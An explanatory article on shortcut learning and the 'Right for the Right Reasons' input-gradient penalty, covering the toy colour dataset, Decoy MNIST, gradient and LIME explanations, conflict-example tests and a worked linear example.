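# Explanation-based penalties that make a model learn a different rule from redundant data

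## Why can training data fit more than one rule?

Training data often contain several patterns that each predict the right answer, and a neural network may come to rely on the wrong one. Researchers developed explanation penalties to address this problem. An explanation penalty is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. An explanation, in this sense, is some measure of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output, and the penalty grows when the explanation assigns importance to features that a person has marked as irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed a penalty of this kind and included a small artificial dataset that makes the problem easy to see.

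Each image in Ross and colleagues' toy colour dataset is a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, and each pixel has one of four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, according to the slides for their conference talk, at least two corners differ and at least two of the top-middle pixels match.

Suppose the colours are red, green, blue and yellow. A class 1 image might have four red corners and a top row that runs red, blue, green, yellow, red. A class 2 image might have the top row red, green, green, blue, red, with a blue and a yellow corner at the bottom. The other 18 pixels can be anything. Checking only the corners is enough to sort both images correctly, and so is checking only the top-middle pixels. This is true of every image in the dataset, because the two properties always occur together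 or not at all. Each check is a *sufficient rule*, one that alone predicts all or nearly all training labels correctly. Two or more sufficient rules in the same training data are *redundant rules*.

In random images, one pattern would often appear without the other. Four corners can be coloured in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and all the corners match in only 4 of them. Three top-middle pixels can be coloured in 4³ = 64 ways, of which 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 have no repeated colour. So about 1.6% of random images have the corner pattern, and 37.5% have the top-middle pattern. About 38% have exactly one of the two. These are *conflict examples*, inputs on which the rules give different answers, and the dataset excludes all of them.

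Both rules give perfect accuracy, but one may be easier to learn. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule could be harder because its pattern comes in 24 forms and the corner pattern in only 4. In a batch of class 1 images, each corner setting therefore appears six times as often, on average, as each top-middle setting. A half-trained network that compared just two pixels would also do better with the corners. Two given corners always match in class 1, and if class 2 is otherwise random, they match in 60 of its 252 possible corner settings, or 24%. Two given top-middle pixels never match in class 1, and they match in 16 of the 40 settings possible in class 2, or 40%. Comparing two corners would therefore classify 76% of class 2 correctly, while comparing two top-middle pixels would classify only 40% correctly. These counts don't prove what a particular network will learn, but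 a procedure that improves a model by small steps has more to gain early on from the corners, and the toy network did learn the corner rule.

### What training measures

A *classifier* is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and computes one raw score for each class, the *logit*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

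$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The *training loss* is a number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels. Classifiers usually use *cross-entropy*, which for one example equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

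The cross-entropy formula doesn't refer to corners or any other part of the image, so a network that uses the corners and one that uses the top-middle pixels have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces this ambiguity to teaching by example. People who teach other people usually give reasons along with the answers, whereas a training set holds only inputs and answers. He retells a parable in which a father on a motorway bridge points out sports cars to his son, who concludes that a sports car is a red car. General-purpose penalties, such as one on large weights, narrow the choice among models but contain no information about which rule a person would want.

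### When the rules come apart

Researchers usually check a trained model's *generalisation*, its performance on new data. They estimate it by holding back a test set from training. Whether this check helps depends on what the test set contains.

Test accuracy on the toy colour data can't show which rule a network learned, because the test images obey both rules, just as the training images do. A network that uses the corner rule and one that uses the top-middle rule can both score 100%, so telling them apart requires another method.

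A rule that works on the training data but is unwanted, or fails elsewhere, is a *shortcut*. Ross and colleagues deliberately built one into Decoy MNIST, a variant of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit and 255 is white, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with an almost black one. The shade alone is therefore enough to identify the digit. In the test set the shades are random, so only the shape of the digit still predicts the label. Test accuracy fell to 55% for a network that had reached 96% on ordinary MNIST. Later work still uses the dataset to compare methods, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* describes it as well studied.

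To make their second confounded dataset, Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues took 50 flowers from each of two iris species and joined each flower's four measurements to the 30 measurements of a breast tumour, always pairing each species with the same tumour class. In the resulting 100 rows of 34 numbers, either the flower or the tumour measurements indicate the label. When they removed the four iris measurements at test time, average accuracy dropped from 92% to 81%. This drop may be smaller than the one on Decoy MNIST partly because removing the iris measurements gives the model no false cue, whereas a random square in Decoy MNIST points to a wrong digit.

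A validation set, the portion of the training data that developers set aside for tuning a model, would not have revealed the problem in either case. Ross and colleagues note that validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation set has the same confounds as the training set. Such confounds also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia risk that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered these patients.

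### Why training favours one rule

Cross-entropy does not favour one redundant rule over another, so something else must determine which one a network learns. Experiments suggest that the outcome is far from random. In the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each example pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph, with 0 always matched to a car and 1 to a truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 study in which Shah and colleagues found that every network they trained on this dataset relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photograph for another left the prediction unchanged. Using larger networks, regularisation or ensembles made no difference. The 2026 paper also reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph, so the photograph rule can be learned even though ordinary training did not produce it.

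*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a small network. The network's inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of the examples and the label's opposite in the rest, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger shortcut. The other numbers are noise.

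The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise; the second layer adds up the neurons' outputs with weights of its own. SGD trains both layers together from small random weights. At first the network's output is close to zero, and every example pulls on the weights with about the same force. Write $w_{\text{sp}}$ for a neuron's weight on the shortcut, $w_{\text{sig}}$ for the part of its weights that helps to compute XOR, $\eta$ for the step size and $\theta$ for the size of the initial weights. After a very short phase in which the sign of $w_{\text{sp}}$ comes to match that of the neuron's second-layer weight, the growth per step is roughly

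$$\Delta |w_{\text{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta \|w_{\text{sig}}\| \lesssim \eta\,\|w_{\text{sig}}\| + \eta\,\theta\,\frac{\log^C d}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Both quantities grow exponentially, like money at compound interest. The difference lies in the last term of each expression, the steady deposit, which for XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, logarithms aside. The shortcut gets the larger deposit because $x_3$ correlates with the label by itself, so SGD can increase a neuron's weight on it at once. XOR pays off only for a neuron that already responds to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the right combination.

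So far, the network has only learned the shortcut faster than XOR. In the next phase, the shortcut hinders learning XOR. Once the network classifies the majority of examples correctly and with confidence, their loss is nearly flat and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, even though the network could have learned XOR from them. The exceptions, on which $x_3$ predicts the wrong label, still contribute large gradients, but there are too few of them to make up for this. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, as $d$ grows, accuracy on the majority tends to 100% and accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with roughly as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

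The theorem assumes a very strong shortcut, in which $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ and exceptions become a vanishing share of the data. It also assumes small initial weights, large batches and fresh examples at every step, whereas most real training reuses the same data many times. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a fixed, large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. The network then had separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the shortcut, and the shortcut never disappeared. The only theoretical result for fixed $\lambda$ is an idealised calculation with a single neuron, in which the XOR part grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate falls from 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions to 0.09 when 1% are.

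The theorem does not cover redundant rules, because $\lambda$ is zero when two rules agree on every training example, and zero is just outside the theorem's range. It is hard to see how XOR would do better there, with no exceptions left to correct the shortcut, but that is an extrapolation. The proof also concerns a shortcut that depends on one input and a rule that depends on two. Both rules in the toy colour data require comparing pixels, so the theorem does not predict that a model will learn the corner rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar also note that the theorem covers only two-layer networks and yes-or-no inputs.

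Other accounts propose different causes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its version of MNIST with red and green digits, colour accounts for 25% of the total variance. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the view that SGD is not the cause, since networks with random weights are already biased towards simple functions before training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression, in which a network moves from a simple rule to a complex one only when the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity. If they are right, more data of the same kind will never make a network abandon the simpler of two perfectly redundant rules, because the complex one does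 not improve prediction. More than one of these accounts could be true, and it is not obvious which, if any, explains the preference for corners in the toy colour data.

Training does not always end with a single rule. Ross describes two classes of points on a plane, one with both coordinates positive and the other with both negative. A vertical boundary separates the classes perfectly using only the first coordinate, and a horizontal boundary does so using only the second. The network he trained learned a diagonal boundary, which depends on both.

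## How can one check which rule a model uses?

The diagonal boundary in Ross's example is easy to see because the data have only two coordinates. A toy colour image has 75 coordinates, the red, green and blue values of its 25 pixels, so nobody can draw the boundary. Researchers therefore check the rule indirectly. They measure how sensitive the network's output is to each part of an image, or they change part of the image and see whether the prediction changes.

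### The input gradient

The *input gradient* is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input feature. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input varies. For an output $f$ and an input $x$ with $D$ features, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

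Each component is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same.

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to class 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $p = 0.5$. A small step $v$ from a point on the boundary changes $p$ by about $\nabla_x p \cdot v$. If the step stays on the boundary, $p$ does not change, so this product is zero. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the boundary, and it points into class 1. On a plane, a vertical boundary has a horizontal gradient, whose second component is zero because the classifier ignores the second coordinate. A diagonal boundary has a gradient with two non-zero components.

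Ross and colleagues describe the input gradient as perpendicular to the decision boundary. This is exactly true only for inputs on the boundary. Elsewhere, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface where $p$ has the same value as at the input, and this surface may not be parallel to the boundary.

The size of the gradient also depends on which output one differentiates. Write $s = z_1 - z_2$ for the difference between the two logits, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then

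$$\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x s$$

$$\nabla_x \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_x s$$

$$\nabla_x \left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-2p)\,\nabla_x s$$

The table gives the size of the factor in front of $\nabla_x s$.

| Probability of class 1 | Gradient of probability | Gradient of log probability | Gradient of summed log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
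| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The gradient of a class's probability is largest at the decision boundary and almost disappears when the network is confident in either class. The gradient of the log probability disappears only when the network is confident in that class. The gradient of the summed log probabilities disappears when the network gives all classes equal probability, and remains when it is confident. In the slides for their talk, Ross and colleagues interpret the sum, with its sign reversed, as a distance from total uncertainty. It equals the number of classes times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction. This distance is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so its gradient is zero there.

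With two classes, all three gradients are multiples of $\nabla_x s$, so they rank the pixels of an image in the same order. The choice of gradient matters when someone compares gradients between images or adds them up, as an explanation penalty does. With more classes, the gradients can also differ in direction. In every case, $\nabla_x s$ may itself be close to zero, because a network's logits can level off.

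### Measuring the toy network

To find out which rule the toy network had learned, Ross and colleagues computed the gradient of its predicted probability on test images. For each image, they kept the gradient components whose size was at least 0.67 times that of the largest one. This cutoff usually kept 2–5% of the components, or about two to four of the 75 in a toy image. They then calculated, over 1,000 test images, what share of the kept components fell in the four corners and what share fell in the three top-middle pixels.

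The corners account for 12 of the 75 components and the top-middle pixels for 9. If the large components were scattered at random, 16% of them would be in the corners and 12% in the top-middle pixels. The actual shares almost always added up to 100%, even in networks trained with a penalty, so the 18 irrelevant pixels hardly ever produced a large component. In the network trained without a penalty, the large components were in the corners. Ross and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the corner rule, and they got the same result each time they restarted training from new random weights.

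The cutoff can hide a second rule. If the largest corner component has size 1 and the largest top-middle component has size 0.6, the measure gives the corners 100% and the top-middle pixels 0%, although the output is sensitive to both. Averaging all components within each region would avoid this. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) uses such averages for photographs. It records the mean importance of each meaningful segment in a table covering many images. In its experiments, these tables revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images.

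### Comparing gradients with LIME

Ross and colleagues checked their gradients against LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an earlier method that needs only a model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by hiding patches of an image or deleting words, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting copies more heavily if they resemble the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. A feature gets a large weight if altering it changed the output a lot.

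Ross and colleagues found that the six features with the largest LIME weights in each toy colour image lay in the corners, as did the large gradients. The two methods also gave similar results on messages from internet newsgroups about atheism and Christianity. Every word highlighted by LIME also had a large gradient, with a similar weight. The gradients highlighted further words, including some that were absent from the message but would have changed the prediction if present. Both methods showed that the classifier sensibly associated "church" with Christianity, but also associated "edu" with atheism for no sensible reason. In Decoy MNIST, both traced a misclassified 7 to the grey square in the corner. LIME was better at showing that the body of the digit mattered, because it hides whole patches at a time, while the gradients were better at showing where an extra stroke would turn one digit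 into another.

LIME failed to reveal that the network relied on the iris measurements in Iris-Cancer. The fall in accuracy without those measurements had already shown this, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Changing how LIME altered the inputs did not help. The gradients, however, were large for the iris measurements. Ross and colleagues suggest that LIME works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of the input, which is hard to do with a row of continuous measurements.

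LIME was also far slower, because it has to run the model on every altered copy. Computing a gradient takes about as much work as making one prediction. Ross and colleagues measured the time per explanation on a laptop:

| Dataset | Input features | LIME | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s |
| Toy colours | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s |
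| Newsgroups | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.000520 s |

At these speeds, explaining 1,000 toy images takes about 17 minutes with LIME and about a hundredth of a second with the gradient method. Ross and colleagues give these times only as a rough guide, since they used different versions of LIME and did not optimise their gradient code. Even so, LIME would be too slow to be practical for a penalty that needs new explanations at every training step.

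The two methods' agreement on the toy colours is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be. Both methods approximate the network's behaviour around one image at a time, and Ross and colleagues applied both to images on which the two rules give the same answer.

### Testing behaviour

A conflict example is an image that the two rules classify differently, so it directly tests which rule the network uses. The class 1 image described earlier has four red corners and a top row that runs red, blue, green, yellow, red. Changing the yellow pixel to green produces a conflict. The corners still match, so the corner rule puts the image in class 1, but two top-middle pixels now match, so the top-middle rule puts it in class 2. Changing the bottom-left corner to blue instead produces the reverse conflict. Since each image differs from the original by one pixel, any change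 in the network's prediction must be due to that pixel.

A tester needs both images, because a network may combine the two properties. It might predict class 1 only when both properties are present, or when at least one is, and both rules also fit the training data perfectly.

| Rule the network follows | Corners match, top-middle colour repeats | Corners differ, top-middle colours all different |
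|---|---|---|
| Corner rule | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Top-middle rule | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Both properties required | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Either property enough | Class 1 | Class 1 |

Generating random images and keeping those on which the two rules disagree would make the test unbalanced. It would contain about 38 images with differing corners for every one with matching corners, so a network that required both properties would agree with the corner rule on 97% of the test and appear to ignore the top-middle pixels.

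Neither Ross and colleagues nor the main follow-up paper reports a test with conflict images for the toy task. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the toy colours and marked the most important pixels with white dots on 25 random test images, none of which was a conflict example. The published evidence therefore shows where the networks' outputs are most sensitive on familiar images, but not which class a network would choose if the rules disagreed. A network with large gradients only in the corners would probably follow the corner rule, but this is an inference, because a gradient describes the effect of tinting a pixel very slightly, not of replacing one colour with another.

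*Region randomisation* is useful when nobody can write the rules down. The tester replaces one part of every test image with content unrelated to the label and measures accuracy. A toy network that used only the corners would stay 100% accurate if the top-middle pixels were random and would fall to 50% if the corners were random, assuming equal numbers of each class. Identifying a combined rule again takes both tests. If the network assigned class 1 to any image with either property, randomising the corners would lower accuracy only to 99%, and a tester who ran only that test might conclude that the network ignores the corners. Randomising the top-middle pixels would lower accuracy to 81%, well above the 50% expected from a network that used those pixels alone.

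Shao and colleagues tested VGG-16, a standard image network, by randomising regions of the photographs in two datasets. The first showed leaf tissue that was either healthy or infected with a fungus. Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, when they randomised the background, and 70% when they randomised the leaf instead, so the network evidently relied on the background. The second dataset contained pictures of horses and dogs, some with a tag naming the picture's source. Accuracy was 87% on the original test images, 71% with the tag area randomised and 74% with everything else randomised. Shao and colleagues conclude that the tag area was more informative to the network than the animal, but the last two accuracies differ by only three points, and they give no margin of error.

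Randomising regions of an image can also lower accuracy just because the result looks strange. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point out that altered inputs differ from anything the model saw in training, which makes it hard to say why its performance changed. Filling the regions with normal content that no longer matches the label reduces this problem. A collage dataset described on Ecosyste.ms does this with images made of four blocks, taken from collections of handwritten digits, photographs of objects, clothing and house numbers. Every block predicts the label in training, but only one does in each of the four test sets. An ordinary network focused on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance on the three test sets where the digit didn't predict the label.

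Researchers also use changes of this kind to judge explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two such measures. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the prediction after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest, and "sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those features. Redundant rules can make the two measures disagree. If a network can use either of two rules, removing the features of one may barely change its prediction, even though those features would be enough by themselves.

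### Where gradients can mislead

An input gradient describes the model only near the input where it is computed. If an image lacks the feature that a model uses as a shortcut, an explanation of that image may not reveal the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that relied on a red patch and misclassified a sheep without a patch as a cow.

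The heat map came from Grad-CAM, a related method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and it highlighted mainly the sheep. The researchers had to trace the prediction back to the training images to find the patch. Influence functions are based on the same idea.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar test on many images. Its network had learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of a car. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. The map's peak fell on the square in 96% of images that had it, and on the same spot in 56% of images that didn't. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. Grad-CAM did far better here than with the sheep, but the sheep is a single example, and a shortcut with a fixed position may be easier to locate when it is absent.

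Gradients are also hard to interpret when a network is very confident. After long training, a network may give nearly every training image a probability close to 1, and the gradient of that probability is then tiny everywhere. Dividing the gradient by its largest component, as the 0.67 measure does, restores the contrast within an image unless the gradient has rounded to zero, but it also hides how weak the gradient was. Even a gradient of zero does not prove that a model ignores a feature, because the output may be flat around one input and change further away.

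Gradients can also be large on parts of the input that the model doesn't use. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, stacked in random order. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks were using the digit. Yet the input gradients highlighted both blocks. In what Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*, the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that this can occur in a simplified setting, with a very wide one-hidden-layer network. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

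This last result supports the check on the toy colours, where the relevant pixels are always in the same place. The two cases don't match exactly, because both regions of a toy image carry information about the label and the meaningless pattern carries none.

Shah and colleagues' results for ordinary photographs are less encouraging. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. When fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, the networks trained on the smallest-gradient pixels were more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs did not show this reversal. The experiment measures how much information the pixels contain for a new network, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network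 used.

Recent work gives reasons both to trust gradients and to doubt them. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied why gradient maps look grainy. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of ReLU, the function that sets a neuron's negative sums to zero. Sharper versions gave grainier maps on every dataset they tried. They conclude that the grain reflects abrupt changes in the network's output, so smoothing the map makes it easier to read but less faithful to the network. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, however, cites work in which small changes altered the gradients drastically while the predictions stayed the same.

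*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, a widely used method for scoring features, with interventions inside a language model. SHAP's importance scores for 116 internal features had a correlation of about 0.26 with the effects of changing those features, and the correlation was close to zero for the direction of the effect. These results show how far an explanation can be from a measured effect, although the numbers do not carry over to input gradients of an image classifier. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends using gradient maps for quick inspection and running tests that alter the input to find out what a model relies on.

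However, such tests can only check for a shortcut that someone already suspects, such as the corners. Explanations would be most valuable if they could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted shortcuts and found that explanations were ineffective at exposing them to users who didn't know what to look for. Shortcuts with no visible outline, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. Some explanations also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some methods and proposes a common score for comparing how well they detect unknown shortcuts.

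## How does the input-gradient penalty work?

Suppose someone has identified a shortcut, such as the corners of the toy colour images, and wants a network that doesn't use it. Ross and colleagues have that person mark the unwanted features in the training examples. They then train the network to keep its errors small and its input gradient small at those features. Later papers call this method RRR, after the title *Right for the Right Reasons*.

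### The loss function

For $N$ examples, $D$ features and $K$ classes, the RRR loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\log p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i w_i^2$$

where

$$g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\left(\log p_{n1} + \dots + \log p_{nK}\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_n$ is the correct class.

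The second term is the explanation penalty. In the *mask* $A$, the entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should not use feature $d$ in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. For each marked feature, the penalty adds the square of $g_{nd}$, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to that feature. Squaring makes positive and negative derivatives count equally, and makes one derivative of size 2 count as much as four of size 1. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty.

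The last term is weight decay, which keeps all the weights $w_i$ small. Ross and colleagues used $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$ throughout and $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most experiments, with a network whose two hidden layers had 50 and 30 neurons.

To discourage the corner rule, the mask has ones at the 12 colour values of the corner pixels and zeros at the other 63. No term in the loss singles out the top-middle pixels. A network trained with this mask can learn to use them only because training still lowers the cross-entropy, and using these pixels lowers it without a penalty.

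An image can go without a mask. Its row of $A$ is then all zeros, so it contributes to the cross-entropy as usual and adds nothing to the penalty. RRR reduces to ordinary training if $A$ is zero everywhere, and if $A$ is one everywhere, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to all of its inputs. In 1992, Drucker and Le Cun proposed a similar uniform penalty called "double backpropagation", which, as Ross explains, penalises the input gradient of the training error itself.

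### Why the penalty targets irrelevant features

Ross and colleagues penalize gradients on irrelevant features rather than demanding large gradients on relevant ones, because a good model often has small gradients on relevant features too. If an image clearly shows a 7, brightening one pixel of the stroke should hardly change the prediction. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero. Penalizing irrelevant features also makes annotation easier, since a person can mark a known shortcut without knowing the correct rule.

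Each example can have its own mask because a feature may be irrelevant in one image and important in another. The pixels covered by a source tag in one photograph may show a horse's leg in the next. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square appears in a random corner, and the mask can cover whichever corner that is, which a single list of forbidden features for the whole dataset could not do.

Ross and colleagues point out that people's annotations may be imprecise, which is a reason to penalize use of the marked features rather than delete them, even though deletion would be simpler. Deleting a wrongly marked pixel removes its information completely. The penalty only discourages the network from using the pixel, so the network can still rely on it if doing so improves the fit enough. Deletion would also require a mask for every new image after training, which a network trained with RRR doesn't need.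 Another alternative is to alter the irrelevant features at random during training, but this requires deciding what a realistic alteration looks like for each kind of data.

### How confidence changes the penalty

With two classes, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is $(1-2p)\,\nabla_x s$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $s$ the difference between the two logits. The penalty for one example is therefore

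$$\lambda_1\,(1-2p)^2\sum_{d} A_d\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

The factor $(1-2p)^2$ is 0 when $p = 0.5$, 0.64 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.96 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so the penalty is absent where the network is undecided and close to full strength where it is confident. Early in training, when most probabilities are near 0.5, cross-entropy dominates, and a network may start to learn the shortcut before the penalty grows.

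If the penalty used only the log probability of the correct class instead of the sum over classes, it would almost disappear once the network had fitted the training data, even if the network had done so with the shortcut. For a class 1 example, the factor would be $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.0001 when $p = 0.99$. Ross and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the log probability of whichever class the network rated most likely. They found the sum over classes slightly more stable but the two versions otherwise comparable, so the difference may matter less in practice than the formula suggests. Both worked better than penalising the gradient of the probability itself.

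With $K$ classes, the corresponding gradient is

$$\nabla_x\sum_k\log p_k = \sum_k (1-Kp_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

When the network is almost certain of class $c$, this is approximately $-\sum_{k\neq c}\nabla_x(z_c - z_k)$, which combines a feature's effects on the lead of class $c$ over each other class. Effects of opposite sign can cancel. In Decoy MNIST, a lighter square indicates a lower digit, so lightening the square in an image of a 5 could reduce the lead of 5 over 4 while increasing its lead over 6. The penalty could then be small even though the network uses the square. With two classes, this cancellation cannot occur because the sum has only one term.

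A network can lower the two-class penalty by becoming less sensitive to the marked features, which is the intended result. Moving $p$ towards 0.5 also lowers the penalty but raises the cross-entropy. The network can also lower the penalty by making its output flat around the training examples, even if the output still depends on the shortcut further away.

### A linear example

A two-weight model illustrates how the penalty moves reliance from one redundant feature to another. The example is not from the published experiments, and it penalises the gradient of the logit directly, without the factor $(1-2p)^2$.

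Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and both features equal the label in every training example. The model's logit is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the model predicts +1 when the logit is positive. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in the training data, the fit depends only on the sum $s = w_1 + w_2$. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give the correct class a probability of 98%.

Suppose that $x_1$ is the shortcut. The derivative of the logit with respect to $x_1$ is $w_1$, so the explanation penalty is $a w_1^2$, where $a$ is its strength. With weight decay of strength $b$, the model minimises

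$$b\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + a\,w_1^2$$

for a given $s$. Substituting $w_2 = s - w_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2(a+b)\,w_1 - 2b\,(s-w_1) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_1 = \frac{s\,b}{a+2b}$$

The table shows the result for $s = 4$ and $b = 0.1$. The last column is the probability of class +1 for the conflict example $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$.

| Penalty strength $a$ | $w_1$ (shortcut) | $w_2$ | Probability of +1 in the conflict |
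|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 3.95 | 2% |

Without the penalty, the model uses both features equally and gives both classes equal probability when the features disagree. With $a = 0.8$, it then follows $x_2$ with 96% confidence. All four models classify every training example correctly.

The shortcut weight shrinks steadily but never reaches zero, because the weight-decay penalty is smaller when the sum is split between two features than when it is all on one. Without weight decay ($b = 0$), any positive $a$ would bring $w_1$ to exactly zero. If $a$ were also zero, nothing would determine how the sum is divided.

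The mask is essential because penalising both gradients equally would replace $b$ with $a+b$ and leave the weights at (2, 2). *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of defences against deliberately corrupted training data, also finds that in linear regression, a penalty on all input gradients is equivalent to stronger weight decay. Ross compares the uniform penalty to ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) applied to a network's local linear approximation. By the same analogy, RRR is ridge regression with much heavier weight decay on the marked features.

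### When switching costs accuracy

Switching from one fully redundant feature to the other doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can lower the model's confidence. Suppose $s$ is no longer fixed at 4 and the model also minimises average cross-entropy, still with $b = 0.1$. The best value of $s$ is then about 1.63 without the penalty and 1.24 with $a = 0.8$. The probability of the correct class falls from 84% to 78%, and accuracy stays at 100%.

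*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves that in kernel ridge regression, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples, a stronger penalty on all input gradients always increases the squared error on the training labels. In classification, a larger squared error does not necessarily mean more mistakes, as the two-feature model shows.

Switching rules does lower training accuracy when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the other rule. Suppose that $x_1$ still equals every label but $x_2$ equals only 90% of them. A model with $w_1 > w_2$ classifies every training example correctly. A model with $w_2 > w_1$ follows $x_2$ whenever the features disagree, so it gets 10% of the examples wrong. To make $w_2$ the larger weight, the penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the cross-entropy of those mistakes.

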